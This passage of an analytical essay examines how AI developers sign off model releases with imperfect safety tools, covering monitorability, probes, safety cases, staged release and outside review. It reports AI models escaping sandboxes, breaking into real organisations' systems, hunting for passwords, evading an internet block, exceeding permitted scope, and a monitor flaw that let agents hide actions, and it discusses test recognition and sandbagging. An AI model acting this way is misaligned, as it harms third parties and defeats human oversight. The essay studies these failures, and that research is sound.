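The overall rating has a similar weakness. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 did not add significantly to the overall risk because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and about as well aligned. But Opus 4.8 was available to everyone, while only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic recognised this difference and considered two additional dangers, sabotage at other AI developers and interference with government decisions. It described its ability to monitor the model's use as a weak protection against both. The "very low" rating may still be correct, but Anthropic gave no probability or range to show how much these uncertainties mattered.

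### OpenAI's contrasting decisions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 despite its reduced chain-of-thought monitorability. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and it is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. When monitorability falls, finding no signs of misbehaviour in the chain of thought is weaker evidence that the model is behaving well.

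Astra had also reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so one source of evidence had become less reliable just as mistakes could do more harm. The release shows that a known decline in a monitoring tool was not enough by itself to stop a launch. It doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the problem, because the company had other evidence, including behavioural tests of deception and of obedience to restrictions, and assessments by two outside testers.

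Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests. This is the most direct case of an imperfect alignment test stopping a release, and OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to launch.

The two decisions are consistent if OpenAI treated warning signs as stronger evidence than missing information. A model that oversteps its permissions in tests has shown a specific fault that engineers can try to fix. Reduced monitorability means the model may have faults that nobody can see, and that possibility is easier to set aside when a launch is close. Weighing evidence this way could be reasonable, but it could also favour models whose faults are hard to observe. OpenAI has not published enough of its deliberations to show which better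 describes its thinking, and it began revising its review process soon after the two decisions.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

In July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Opus 4.7, had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the attack in August. None of the targets had agreed to be tested.

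Anthropic's incidents went back to April, yet in late May the company was still describing the alignment of Opus 4.7 as "broadly unconcerning". That description now looks too favourable, but Anthropic had noticed in testing that its models sometimes pushed past restrictions. The Mythos Preview card describes earlier versions of that model searching for passwords and trying to escape restricted environments to finish their tasks. The Opus 4.8 card reports rare attempts to get round a block on internet access. Anthropic had apparently underestimated how much damage this behaviour could do.

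A model's belief that it is in a test may even have contributed. In one attempt to get past the block on internet access, Opus 4.8 reasoned that it was doing "a legitimate data-retrieval task in an evaluation sandbox". This belief seems to have made the model more willing to evade a restriction, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. If a model breaking into a real company thinks the company is part of an exercise, that belief makes it more dangerous. It is uncertain whether this happened in the July incidents.

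The incidents are also an imperfect check on the assessments. They took place in cybersecurity evaluations, where the models were supposed to attack something, and the barriers around those evaluations had failed. That is very different from helping a customer with a spreadsheet. But a developer can't dismiss them as artefacts of testing, because the incidents affected real organisations.

### Why the record gives no error rate

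The tools' sensitivity is the share of problems they catch, so calculating it requires the number they caught as well as the number they missed. The number of bad surprises per release leaves out the problems caught. Suppose two developers each discover three dangerous behaviours that their tests missed. If the first developer's tests had caught three others before release and the second's had caught 27, their sensitivities would be 50 and 90 percent, even though published incidents alone would make the two look equally bad.

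Neither number is available for real developers. Misses become known only when someone notices the behaviour, investigates it and discloses it. There is also no agreed way to count successes. Anthropic fixed various problems that it found by monitoring Mythos Preview during training, but one fix might have removed a single harmless habit or prevented several serious incidents.

The assessments are hard to score because they seldom make predictions that a single incident could disprove, such as that a model will never attack a real company. An incident does not disprove a statement that the risk of significant harm is very low, because unlikely events sometimes happen and people can disagree about whether the harm was significant. Many assessments also combined evidence from several tools and from early use by staff, so even a definite mistake could not be traced to any one source.

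False alarms are even harder to count, because a developer that withholds a model can't find out whether the alarm was right. For example, nobody knows whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have caused harm in public use.

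## Sign-off procedures designed for imperfect tools

A developer can decide in advance how to limit the damage when a tool is wrong, though writing rules won't make the tool more accurate. Each procedure below guards against a different mistake. Only some have evidence of an effect, and the others rest mostly on argument.

| Procedure | Mistake it guards against | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds fixed before testing | Moving the bar after an unwelcome result | Argument |
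| Trials on known flaws | Relying on a tool that can't find the problem | Auditing games, replays of real failures |
| Coverage reported with each clean result | Reading "not examined" as "not present" | Argument |
| One-way rule for alarms | Treating a weak clean result as permission | Arithmetic, for some tools |
| Staged release | Missing problems that appear only in use | Problems caught during internal use |
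| Safety case | Leaving gaps between the tests and the conclusion | Argument |
| Statement of understanding | Approving something nobody understands | One trial, with a fictional company |
| Outside review | Missing what the developer overlooks or would rather not find | Weaknesses found in a pilot |

### Thresholds fixed before the test

Before testing starts, the panel writes down which results would stop the release. After an alarm, anyone who wants to launch has a reason to argue that the threshold was too strict, and may sincerely believe it. A written threshold lets others see when it has been changed, though it doesn't prevent that argument. For example, the change was visible when Anthropic reworded its weapons threshold shortly before assessing Claude Opus 4.8.

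The panel also needs to settle the scoring rule, since METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, describes another scoring choice. When GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes the test more likely to overstate a dangerous capability than to miss one. This choice about which error to prefer is defensible, but Martino Lena objects that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical detail.

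Most existing thresholds concern what a model can do rather than how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) placed sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its "research categories", for which the company was still developing evaluations. A panel worried about deception would have to set its own threshold.

More recently, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared industry limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. At the first limit, it would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and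 doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal doesn't specify how the limits would be enforced.

### Trials on known flaws

A developer can test a tool on a mix of models with known flaws and models without them, so that she can count false alarms too. The people running the tool shouldn't know which models are which. If the tool performs no better than reading the transcript, its clean results shouldn't count towards approval. In one trial of this kind, Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing game, several plausible tools barely helped an investigator.

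The same precaution works for explanations. Sanchez and Yu recommend that experts review a method's output blind, alongside "negative controls" that the method did not support. In one heart disease study they describe, biologists judged an algorithm's top-ranked gene interactions without knowing that mid-ranked and random ones were mixed in. Sanchez and Yu also want developers to test a method on dozens of varied tasks and state where it does and doesn't apply.

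A developer can also test its safeguards on its own past failures, since planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. In limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations and monitoring. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company classed everything they missed as low-severity. These included an unsuccessful attempt to connect to other employees' machines, which some people would consider more serious.

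OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. These replays are good evidence that the monitoring improved on known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying the old failures. Replaying known misbehaviour also doesn't measure the false positive rate.

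### Coverage reported with every clean result

Anyone who reports "no deception detected" should add how often the detector misses deceptive replies and which kinds of work the tests didn't cover. Two short sentences are enough for this.

Apollo Research has agreed to something similar in its work inside OpenAI. Its reports will state their limitations, including questions it could not assess, according to thezvi. But nobody appears to have measured whether such statements change approvers' decisions, and one example gives some reason to doubt that they do. METR published a wide confidence interval with its time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, and many readers still treated the estimate as precise. A company could make the coverage statement harder to ignore by requiring the approver to explain, for each untested area, why the release is acceptable anyway.

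### Letting alarms stop a release

Under a one-way rule, an alarm can stop a release, but a clean result can't permit one by itself. This suits the invented release tool, whose alarms are much stronger evidence than its clean results. It would not suit a tool that caught 99 percent of dangerous models but also flagged half of the safe ones. An alarm from that tool would only double the odds of danger, while a clean result would divide them by 50. The developer should calculate how much each result changes the odds before adopting the rule.

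The rule can also block too many releases. A safe model that goes through ten independent tests, each with a 10 percent false positive rate, has a 65 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. If every alarm were final, the company would withhold most of its safe models, or its staff would learn to ignore alarms. An alarm should therefore stop the release until someone shows it was false, preferably someone who isn't responsible for the launch.

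OpenAI applies a version of this rule to training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers first read the model's activations at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

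The 30-minute limit matters because people under pressure can otherwise postpone a decision indefinitely. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, says the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. Acting on the warning might not have prevented the attack, but the employees had no power to make anyone stop and check.

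### Staged release and layers of protection

In November 2026, OpenAI described four layers of protection whose importance changes between research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, when it is least sure how a model will behave, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring. As more people get access to the model, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls. The safety review before each new stage covers both the model and its safeguards.

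The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so strict safeguards applied only at public release would have come too late. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet. It keeps models inside sandboxes and virtual machines, and has its strongest models try to break out of them.

These barriers failed on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company has also built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, even if a research project has no off switch of its own.

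The September incident is evidence for having more than one layer, since monitoring caught what containment missed. It was also a fairer test of the monitoring than the replays were, because it was a new failure. But it is a single success, and nobody can count the incidents the monitoring missed. Several layers also help much less if they tend to fail together.

The evidence for staging is better. OpenAI's long-running model and Claude Mythos Preview both misbehaved in internal use in ways their developers had not expected from earlier tests. In each case, the developer learned of the problem before the public had access.

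A small stage can reveal only fairly common problems, though. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 internal tasks without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.03 percent. Over 10 million public uses, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures. Staff may also use the model differently from the public. The developer therefore needs a fresh review at each stage, with the option of going back to an earlier one.

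### One branch of a safety case

Someone has to explain how test results support the conclusion that a model is safe enough, because the results alone don't settle the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to give this explanation, and that a safety case is one way to do it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers in other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

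A safety case divides its main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. For example, one smaller claim might be that the model deceives users in fewer than 2 percent of its replies in ordinary conversation. As evidence, the developer might report that her deception detector raised no alarms on 300 replies, each from a different conversation.

A colleague objects that, with a 5 percent false positive rate, the detector should have raised about 15 false alarms even if all 300 replies were honest. The chance of it raising none is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. Either the detector wasn't working or these replies were very unlike the ones used to measure its error rates. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater because, unless someone can answer it, the evidence no longer supports the claim.

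Suppose the developer discovers that a software update disconnected the detector. She reconnects it and repeats the test, this time adding 20 replies she knows are deceptive. The detector flags 16 of these, which is consistent with its original sensitivity of 80 percent. It also flags 17 of the 300 ordinary replies, and staff check all 17 and find them honest.

The evidence now supports the claim, but some doubt remains. The detector misses about a fifth of deceptive replies, so the upper bound on the deception rate is 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25 percent. Catching 16 out of 20 is also compatible with a sensitivity as low as 56 percent, which would raise the bound to about 1.8 percent, just below the 2 percent in the claim. The developer should record this doubt and note that this branch doesn't cover software work. If the main claim includes software work, she needs to add a branch for it or narrow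 the claim.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before frontier training runs continue. In the proposal, it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The documentation must cover the training, the containment of the model and the monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time,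 training pauses automatically. Discovering a new problem that might invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

These rules address several of the mistakes that Rae and Alexander found in earlier disasters. The dissenting report makes it someone's job to look for danger, and the veto means a doubtful reviewer doesn't have to persuade the others. But all the veto-holders are OpenAI executives, so they may feel the same commercial pressure. OpenAI says it is putting the rules into practice and that its new requirements slow down releases. It has not published evidence that the rules improve its decisions. There is also a separate dispute over whether safety cases can create false confidence.

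### Asking approvers to show what they understand

A good safety case used to be reasonable evidence that its writers understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is becoming less reliable, because teams work under time pressure and AI can now generate documents that look coherent without anyone understanding them. In August, the group proposed a method for checking directly whether the writers understand the system.

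The method produces two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, adds checks to an ordinary safety case. Its writers check whether the safety argument is coherent, whether evidence supports it, and whether it agrees with outside knowledge. They also list the argument's deliberate simplifications and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision. For example, the assumption that all test conversations are independent is false but may be close enough.

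The approver writes the second document, a Personal Understanding Statement. It claims that she understands four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be making instead of some alternative. For each one, she has to show that she can do five things:

- **Reason:** trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
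- **Explain:** describe the argument in her own words.
- **Predict:** say what would happen to the argument if, for instance, one piece of evidence turned out to be weak.
- **Challenge:** come up with serious objections.
- **Revise:** say how the argument would have to change to meet them.

Barrett and colleagues suggest tests for these abilities. An approver might defend the case without AI help, or try to find the flaw in a plausible AI-generated analysis. She may rely on experts for parts she can't reconstruct, but she must say where she does so and why their understanding deserves her trust.

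The executive also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. Each entry records how well she understands the item and whether her decision depends on it. For example, she might write that she doesn't know how an activation oracle works internally, which is acceptable because only its error rates matter to her decision. But if her approval depends on whether those error rates apply to natural flaws, and she doesn't know, she has to find out, justify relying on someone else's answer, or refuse to decide. She records even vague unease, as a reason to look for an awkward fact that someone has played down.

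A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the method's developer. They played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team had to show that the risk of injury was very low and that faulty code would cause less than $10 million in damage.

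They started from a real safety case by Google DeepMind, which claimed that scheming by its models could not cause severe harm when Google used them internally. The argument did not transfer to RobotCorp because it relied partly on Google's own oversight, which a customer might not have, and because Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The team narrowed the proposed use to product development and added further controls. They still lacked evidence that the controls would work, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in controls and gather more evidence.

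The checks also showed the team that they had not considered an AI manipulating employees or helping a malicious one. They realised this after comparing their case with official British guidance on insider threats. Writing the personal statements then made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of the case, although they had built it themselves.

This trial was a useful test of whether the method can be carried out, but it provides little evidence that the method improves decisions. Barrett and colleagues designed tests for approvers but never ran them on real decision-makers. They had no comparison team using an ordinary safety case, and some of the people judging the method had helped create it. They also leave open how a chief executive can justify relying on a technology chief, who relies on a research head, who in turn relies on safety engineers.

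### Outside review

Outside reviewers can find problems that a company's own staff missed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a pilot in July and August 2026 in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. This is the clearest evidence that outside review can improve a tool that sign-off decisions depend on. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it uses, but the reviewers had not verified this.

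Reviewers can only find problems in what they are allowed to see. Anthropic has given six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its permission to publish.

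OpenAI's four embedded assessors have narrower terms. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who says no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would at least cover how test results inform release decisions.

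Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Outside reviewers therefore rely on imperfect tools too, like the companies they review.

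Payment could also affect a reviewer's independence. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, but its relationship with Goodfire looks more commercial. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and thezvi thinks Goodfire's assessment resembles contract work. Even an unpaid reviewer may worry about not being invited back, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

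Most of these arrangements are voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House accord of September 2026. Associated Press reported that month that six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, but from 2028 an Illinois law will require audits of the companies it covers. Even a compulsory audit will be of limited use if the developer picks the auditor and decides what the auditor can see.

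Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a company, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, whether or not the company cooperates. Martino Lena argues that the Office should also publish a list of the judgement calls developers have to make, such as how to score a refusal or when to stop testing. Companies would then have to disclose and explain each choice, which would let the Office compare choices across companies.

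## Arguments for and against relying on imperfect tools

Careful procedures can limit the damage from a wrong result, but people still disagree about whether results from weak tools should count towards approval at all. They mostly accept the same facts about the tools' accuracy. Some would use any informative signal. Others would judge each use of a model by outside checks, whatever researchers know about its internals. Still others worry that partial evidence reassures people more than it informs them, and a few would hold models back until the tools improve.

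### Using every informative signal

Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once hoped that interpretability would reliably show whether an AI system was deceiving people, but he had given up that hope by 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking and believes no single approach will guarantee safety.

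Nanda is pessimistic partly because models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb and special cases alongside some tidy structure. Researchers might find a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, they can't tell whether they missed it. To tell, they would need to know how much of the model they had understood and whether even 99 percent was enough. He is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate a problem than to rule one out.

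He still wants developers to use the tools because he thinks behavioural tests have equally serious flaws. A model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this, but reading its activations might. The readings would often be wrong, but for different reasons than the tests, so they could catch some of what the tests miss even if they were less accurate overall.

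If behavioural tests miss 40 of 100 dangerous models, a second set that misses the same 40 adds nothing, even though it catches 60 percent. An interpretability tool that catches only 30 percent of dangerous models, but whose errors are unrelated to those of the tests, would catch about 12 of the 40.

Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar argument about safeguards in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, concluding that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the others. They examined seven techniques for making models safe, rather than tools for testing them, and tentatively found that many share weaknesses.

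Nanda's argument therefore depends on whether interpretability tools fail in different cases from behavioural tests. The best evidence that they can comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had stated something it had reason to believe was false. They then tried a probe on two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one falsely and one truthfully. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader had essentially no way to tell which model was lying. The probe flagged 94 percent of the lies and 3 percent of the honest denials.

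The researchers had to use models with a known hidden goal, and planted flaws may be easier to detect than natural ones. The probes' advantage was also much smaller when the text contained evidence. In one set of tests, AI agents secretly worked on a task the user had not asked for, but their actions were visible. The best probe scored an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the actions. Similarly, Karvonen and colleagues' tools did not help a predictor that could already read the transcript. Internal readings probably add most when the model's visible behaviour does not reveal the answer.

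The quality of the tool matters too. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that their probes detected hidden goals in a setting where an earlier study had found probes ineffective.

A tool can also lose its independence through use. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says developers should treat interpretability like a hidden exam. Even if they never train a model directly on the tool's output, information about the exam gradually leaks into the training as they repeatedly consult the tool and adjust the training in response.

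Fixing problems that a tool finds during training, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, may improve the model, but it makes the tool's readings somewhat weaker evidence for the release decision. A developer could avoid this by keeping one tool out of training and using it only for the release decision.

Even an independent signal may be weak. In the invented release example with a 10 percent prior, one clean result lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to 4.7 percent. A clean result from a second, independent tool that catches only 30 percent of dangerous models (with the same 10 percent false positive rate) lowers it to 3.7 percent, which is still too high for release. An approver might be far more impressed by a description of the model's thoughts than such a small drop warrants, much as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were by their charts. Nanda's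 case for using every signal works only if people give each one roughly the weight its error rates justify.

### Judging the use instead of the mechanism

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that an explanation of how a model works can be useful evidence, but that it is a fallacy to make it the decisive condition for using the model. In their view, even an exact explanation would not settle what a hospital should use the model for, who should watch for mistakes or what patients could do if it harmed them.

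The same model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management problem, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Approval should therefore cover a particular use, because a model that is safe for drafting letters may be unsafe for diagnosis.

People may also understand a fault without being able to correct it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study with a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations and how well the model's output reflected them.

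Their main comparison is with surgeons. Nobody can explain the brain processes behind a surgeon's decisions, but a hospital lets her operate because she has passed examinations, worked under supervision and has a record that others can check. She can be sued, and she can lose her licence. Konrad and colleagues want something similar for AI, and set six requirements for each use:

- The approval covers a defined area of work.
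- Someone independent can check the outputs.
- Someone monitors performance after release.
- A named person or organisation is responsible.
- People affected by a decision can challenge it.
- Approval can be withdrawn, under conditions set in advance.

Each requirement scores 1 if the deployment meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆).

A deployment that meets five of the six therefore scores 0, whereas an average would give it 83 percent and hide the unmet one. An institution may consider a deployment that scores 1 but doesn't have to approve it.

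Medicine has strong rules for approving devices and reviewing their recommendations, but Konrad and colleagues found that it is much worse at monitoring. They cite a review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 62, or 9 percent, had documents that included a prospective study for post-release surveillance. Some makers may monitor their devices without including a study in these documents. Still, a strict application of Konrad and colleagues' rule would probably block most of the devices in the field they use as a model.

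The comparison with surgeons is also weakest for the failures that worry frontier developers most. Surgical complications are common enough to count, and a surgeon's next patients will mostly resemble her previous ones. A model's worst failure might have no precedent in its record, and hundreds of clean runs are almost no evidence against a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses. Such a fault would also be present in every copy of the model, whereas a surgeon treats one patient at a time. Surgeons may be more careful when an examiner is watching, but people have long experience of how they behave at other times.

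Konrad and colleagues acknowledge that models can recognise tests and underperform on purpose, and that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims. They propose using several kinds of evaluator and publishing their disagreements instead of averaging them away. They admit that these evaluators can still fail, in which case the benefit is a record that others can audit. This record would help after a failure but might not prevent the first one.

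Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability is necessary to fully establish that a model's aims match human ones, because the question is what the model is trying to achieve. But they also call it "largely unsolved" whether interpretability can support credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent. If both claims are right, nobody can yet fully establish that a model is aligned, so a developer who requires proof of alignment before release cannot release any model.

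Konrad and colleagues are right that an explanation is not enough for approval. An explanation is also unnecessary when someone can check every output before acting on it. However, their proposal suits a hospital better than the company that built the model. The hospital can define a task and stop using the model if it performs badly. The developer approves thousands of possible uses at once, and harm can occur during training or internal testing, before any hospital is involved. Konrad and colleagues answer that whoever deploys a general model in a particular setting is responsible for verifying that use, but this still leaves the developer's earlier decisions without an adequate test.

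### Partial evidence and false assurance

A test can look only for problems that someone has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues raise this concern about safety cases, which engineers designed for mature technologies with fairly well-known hazards. A safety case is less useful when hazards are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and it cannot exclude risks that nobody has identified. They warn that relying on safety cases for frontier AI may create a false sense of safety, especially about severe, unpredictable failures. They leave open the question of when safety cases would be appropriate.

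The concern applies equally to a single tool. Suppose the dangers a developer knows about carry a total risk of 4 percent, and dangers missing from its list add another 2 percent. Good tests and repairs reduce the known risk to 1 percent. This halves the total risk from 6 percent to 3 percent, but the safety case covers only the known 1 percent, so an approver who relies on it will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of three.

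Ziosi and colleagues describe another way partial evidence can mislead. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but people can often bring it back with clever prompts or a little more training. A model that passes a test for dangerous knowledge after unlearning may therefore still have that knowledge.

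One remedy is a safety margin, which means stopping at a lower level of measured risk to allow for measurement error. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for such margins, partly because testers may not uncover everything a model can do. Developers often leave them out, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

Critics who worry that imperfect tools give false assurance need to explain what would replace them. If a company stops using its deception detector but keeps the same release dates, its staff must rely on general impressions, early use of the models and any remaining tests. These can also give false assurance, and none is necessarily better at finding deception.

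Whether a clean result can do harm depends largely on what the company would have done without the test. If it would have released the model anyway, a clean result doesn't change the decision, and a worrying result might prevent a mistake. If it would have held the model back, a clean result can lead it to release a dangerous model. The false-assurance objection therefore applies more strongly to cautious companies than to those that release by default.

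A clean result can harm even a company that releases by default if the company then relaxes other precautions, such as by giving the model wider access to its systems or dropping a warning to customers. Something similar may have happened with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made widely available to its staff after a reassuring 24-hour review. A shorter trial with fewer staff might have exposed the same faults at lower risk, but nobody knows whether Anthropic would have chosen that without the review.

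### Waiting for better tools

Another response is to hold a model back until researchers can examine it properly. This would require what Amodei calls an "MRI for AI", a check-up likely to find many kinds of problems, including deception and a desire for power. Developers could scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, as doctors scan patients before and after treatment. In 2025, Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable version within five to ten years.

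Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Sonnet.

More recent evidence is mixed. Karvonen and colleagues' negative results make the 2027 goal look very ambitious. But Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes improved with more training data, so progress may come sooner on narrower questions, such as whether a particular statement is a lie.

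Amodei worried that AI would advance faster than interpretability. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and was very concerned about deploying them without better tools. He called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He proposed more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China, but did not conclude that companies must wait for better tools. If the export limits gave democratic countries a lead of one or two years, those countries could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

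A stricter view follows from Amodei's premises. If deploying a powerful system without understanding it is unacceptable, and developers don't yet understand it, then they should not deploy it. Amodei doubted that companies would slow down, given how much money AI can make, and Nanda expects competition to force deployment before deep understanding is possible. But these predictions about what companies will do don't show that releasing the models would be right.

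Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, holds a more extreme position. ZME Science's *We Don't Know How AI Works* reports that he put the chance of AI ending humanity at 99.999999 percent unless people stop building it altogether. His figure concerns AI in general, but it shows how much a prior can matter. If a developer believed it about her own model, no realistic improvement in the tools would be enough for her to release it. A clean result would have to be more than three billion times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, even with the invented example's costs, which are far too low for human extinction.

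For people with less extreme views, the case for waiting depends on how long the wait would be. In the invented example with a 5 percent prior, using the current tool gives an expected loss of about 23 units. If a tool that caught 95 percent of dangerous models, with a 5 percent false positive rate, were a year away, it would cut the expected loss to about 4 units, so waiting would be worthwhile if the delay caused a loss of less than 19 units. The model would be obsolete after five to ten years, so waiting that long amounts to never releasing it, which has an expected loss of 28.5 units. If a dangerous model could cause ten times as much harm, however, the developer should not release with the current tool anyway, so she would lose nothing by waiting for a better one.

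Delaying a release also deprives customers of any benefits the model would have brought. These could include safety benefits. For example, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to defend their systems. A less careful competitor might also release a similar model first. Developers lose the chance to learn from real use, although they can learn some of the same things from a small internal trial.

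People who want to wait have a reason to keep using today's tools, because they need evidence to persuade everyone else. Amodei thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown "just barely possible", and that such evidence was most likely to come from interpretability. That may be optimistic, because people who distrust the tools could dismiss an alarming reading of a model's activations more easily than a demonstration of dangerous behaviour.

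### Where the positions divide

These disagreements come down to four questions, and each has some evidence that should change people's minds.

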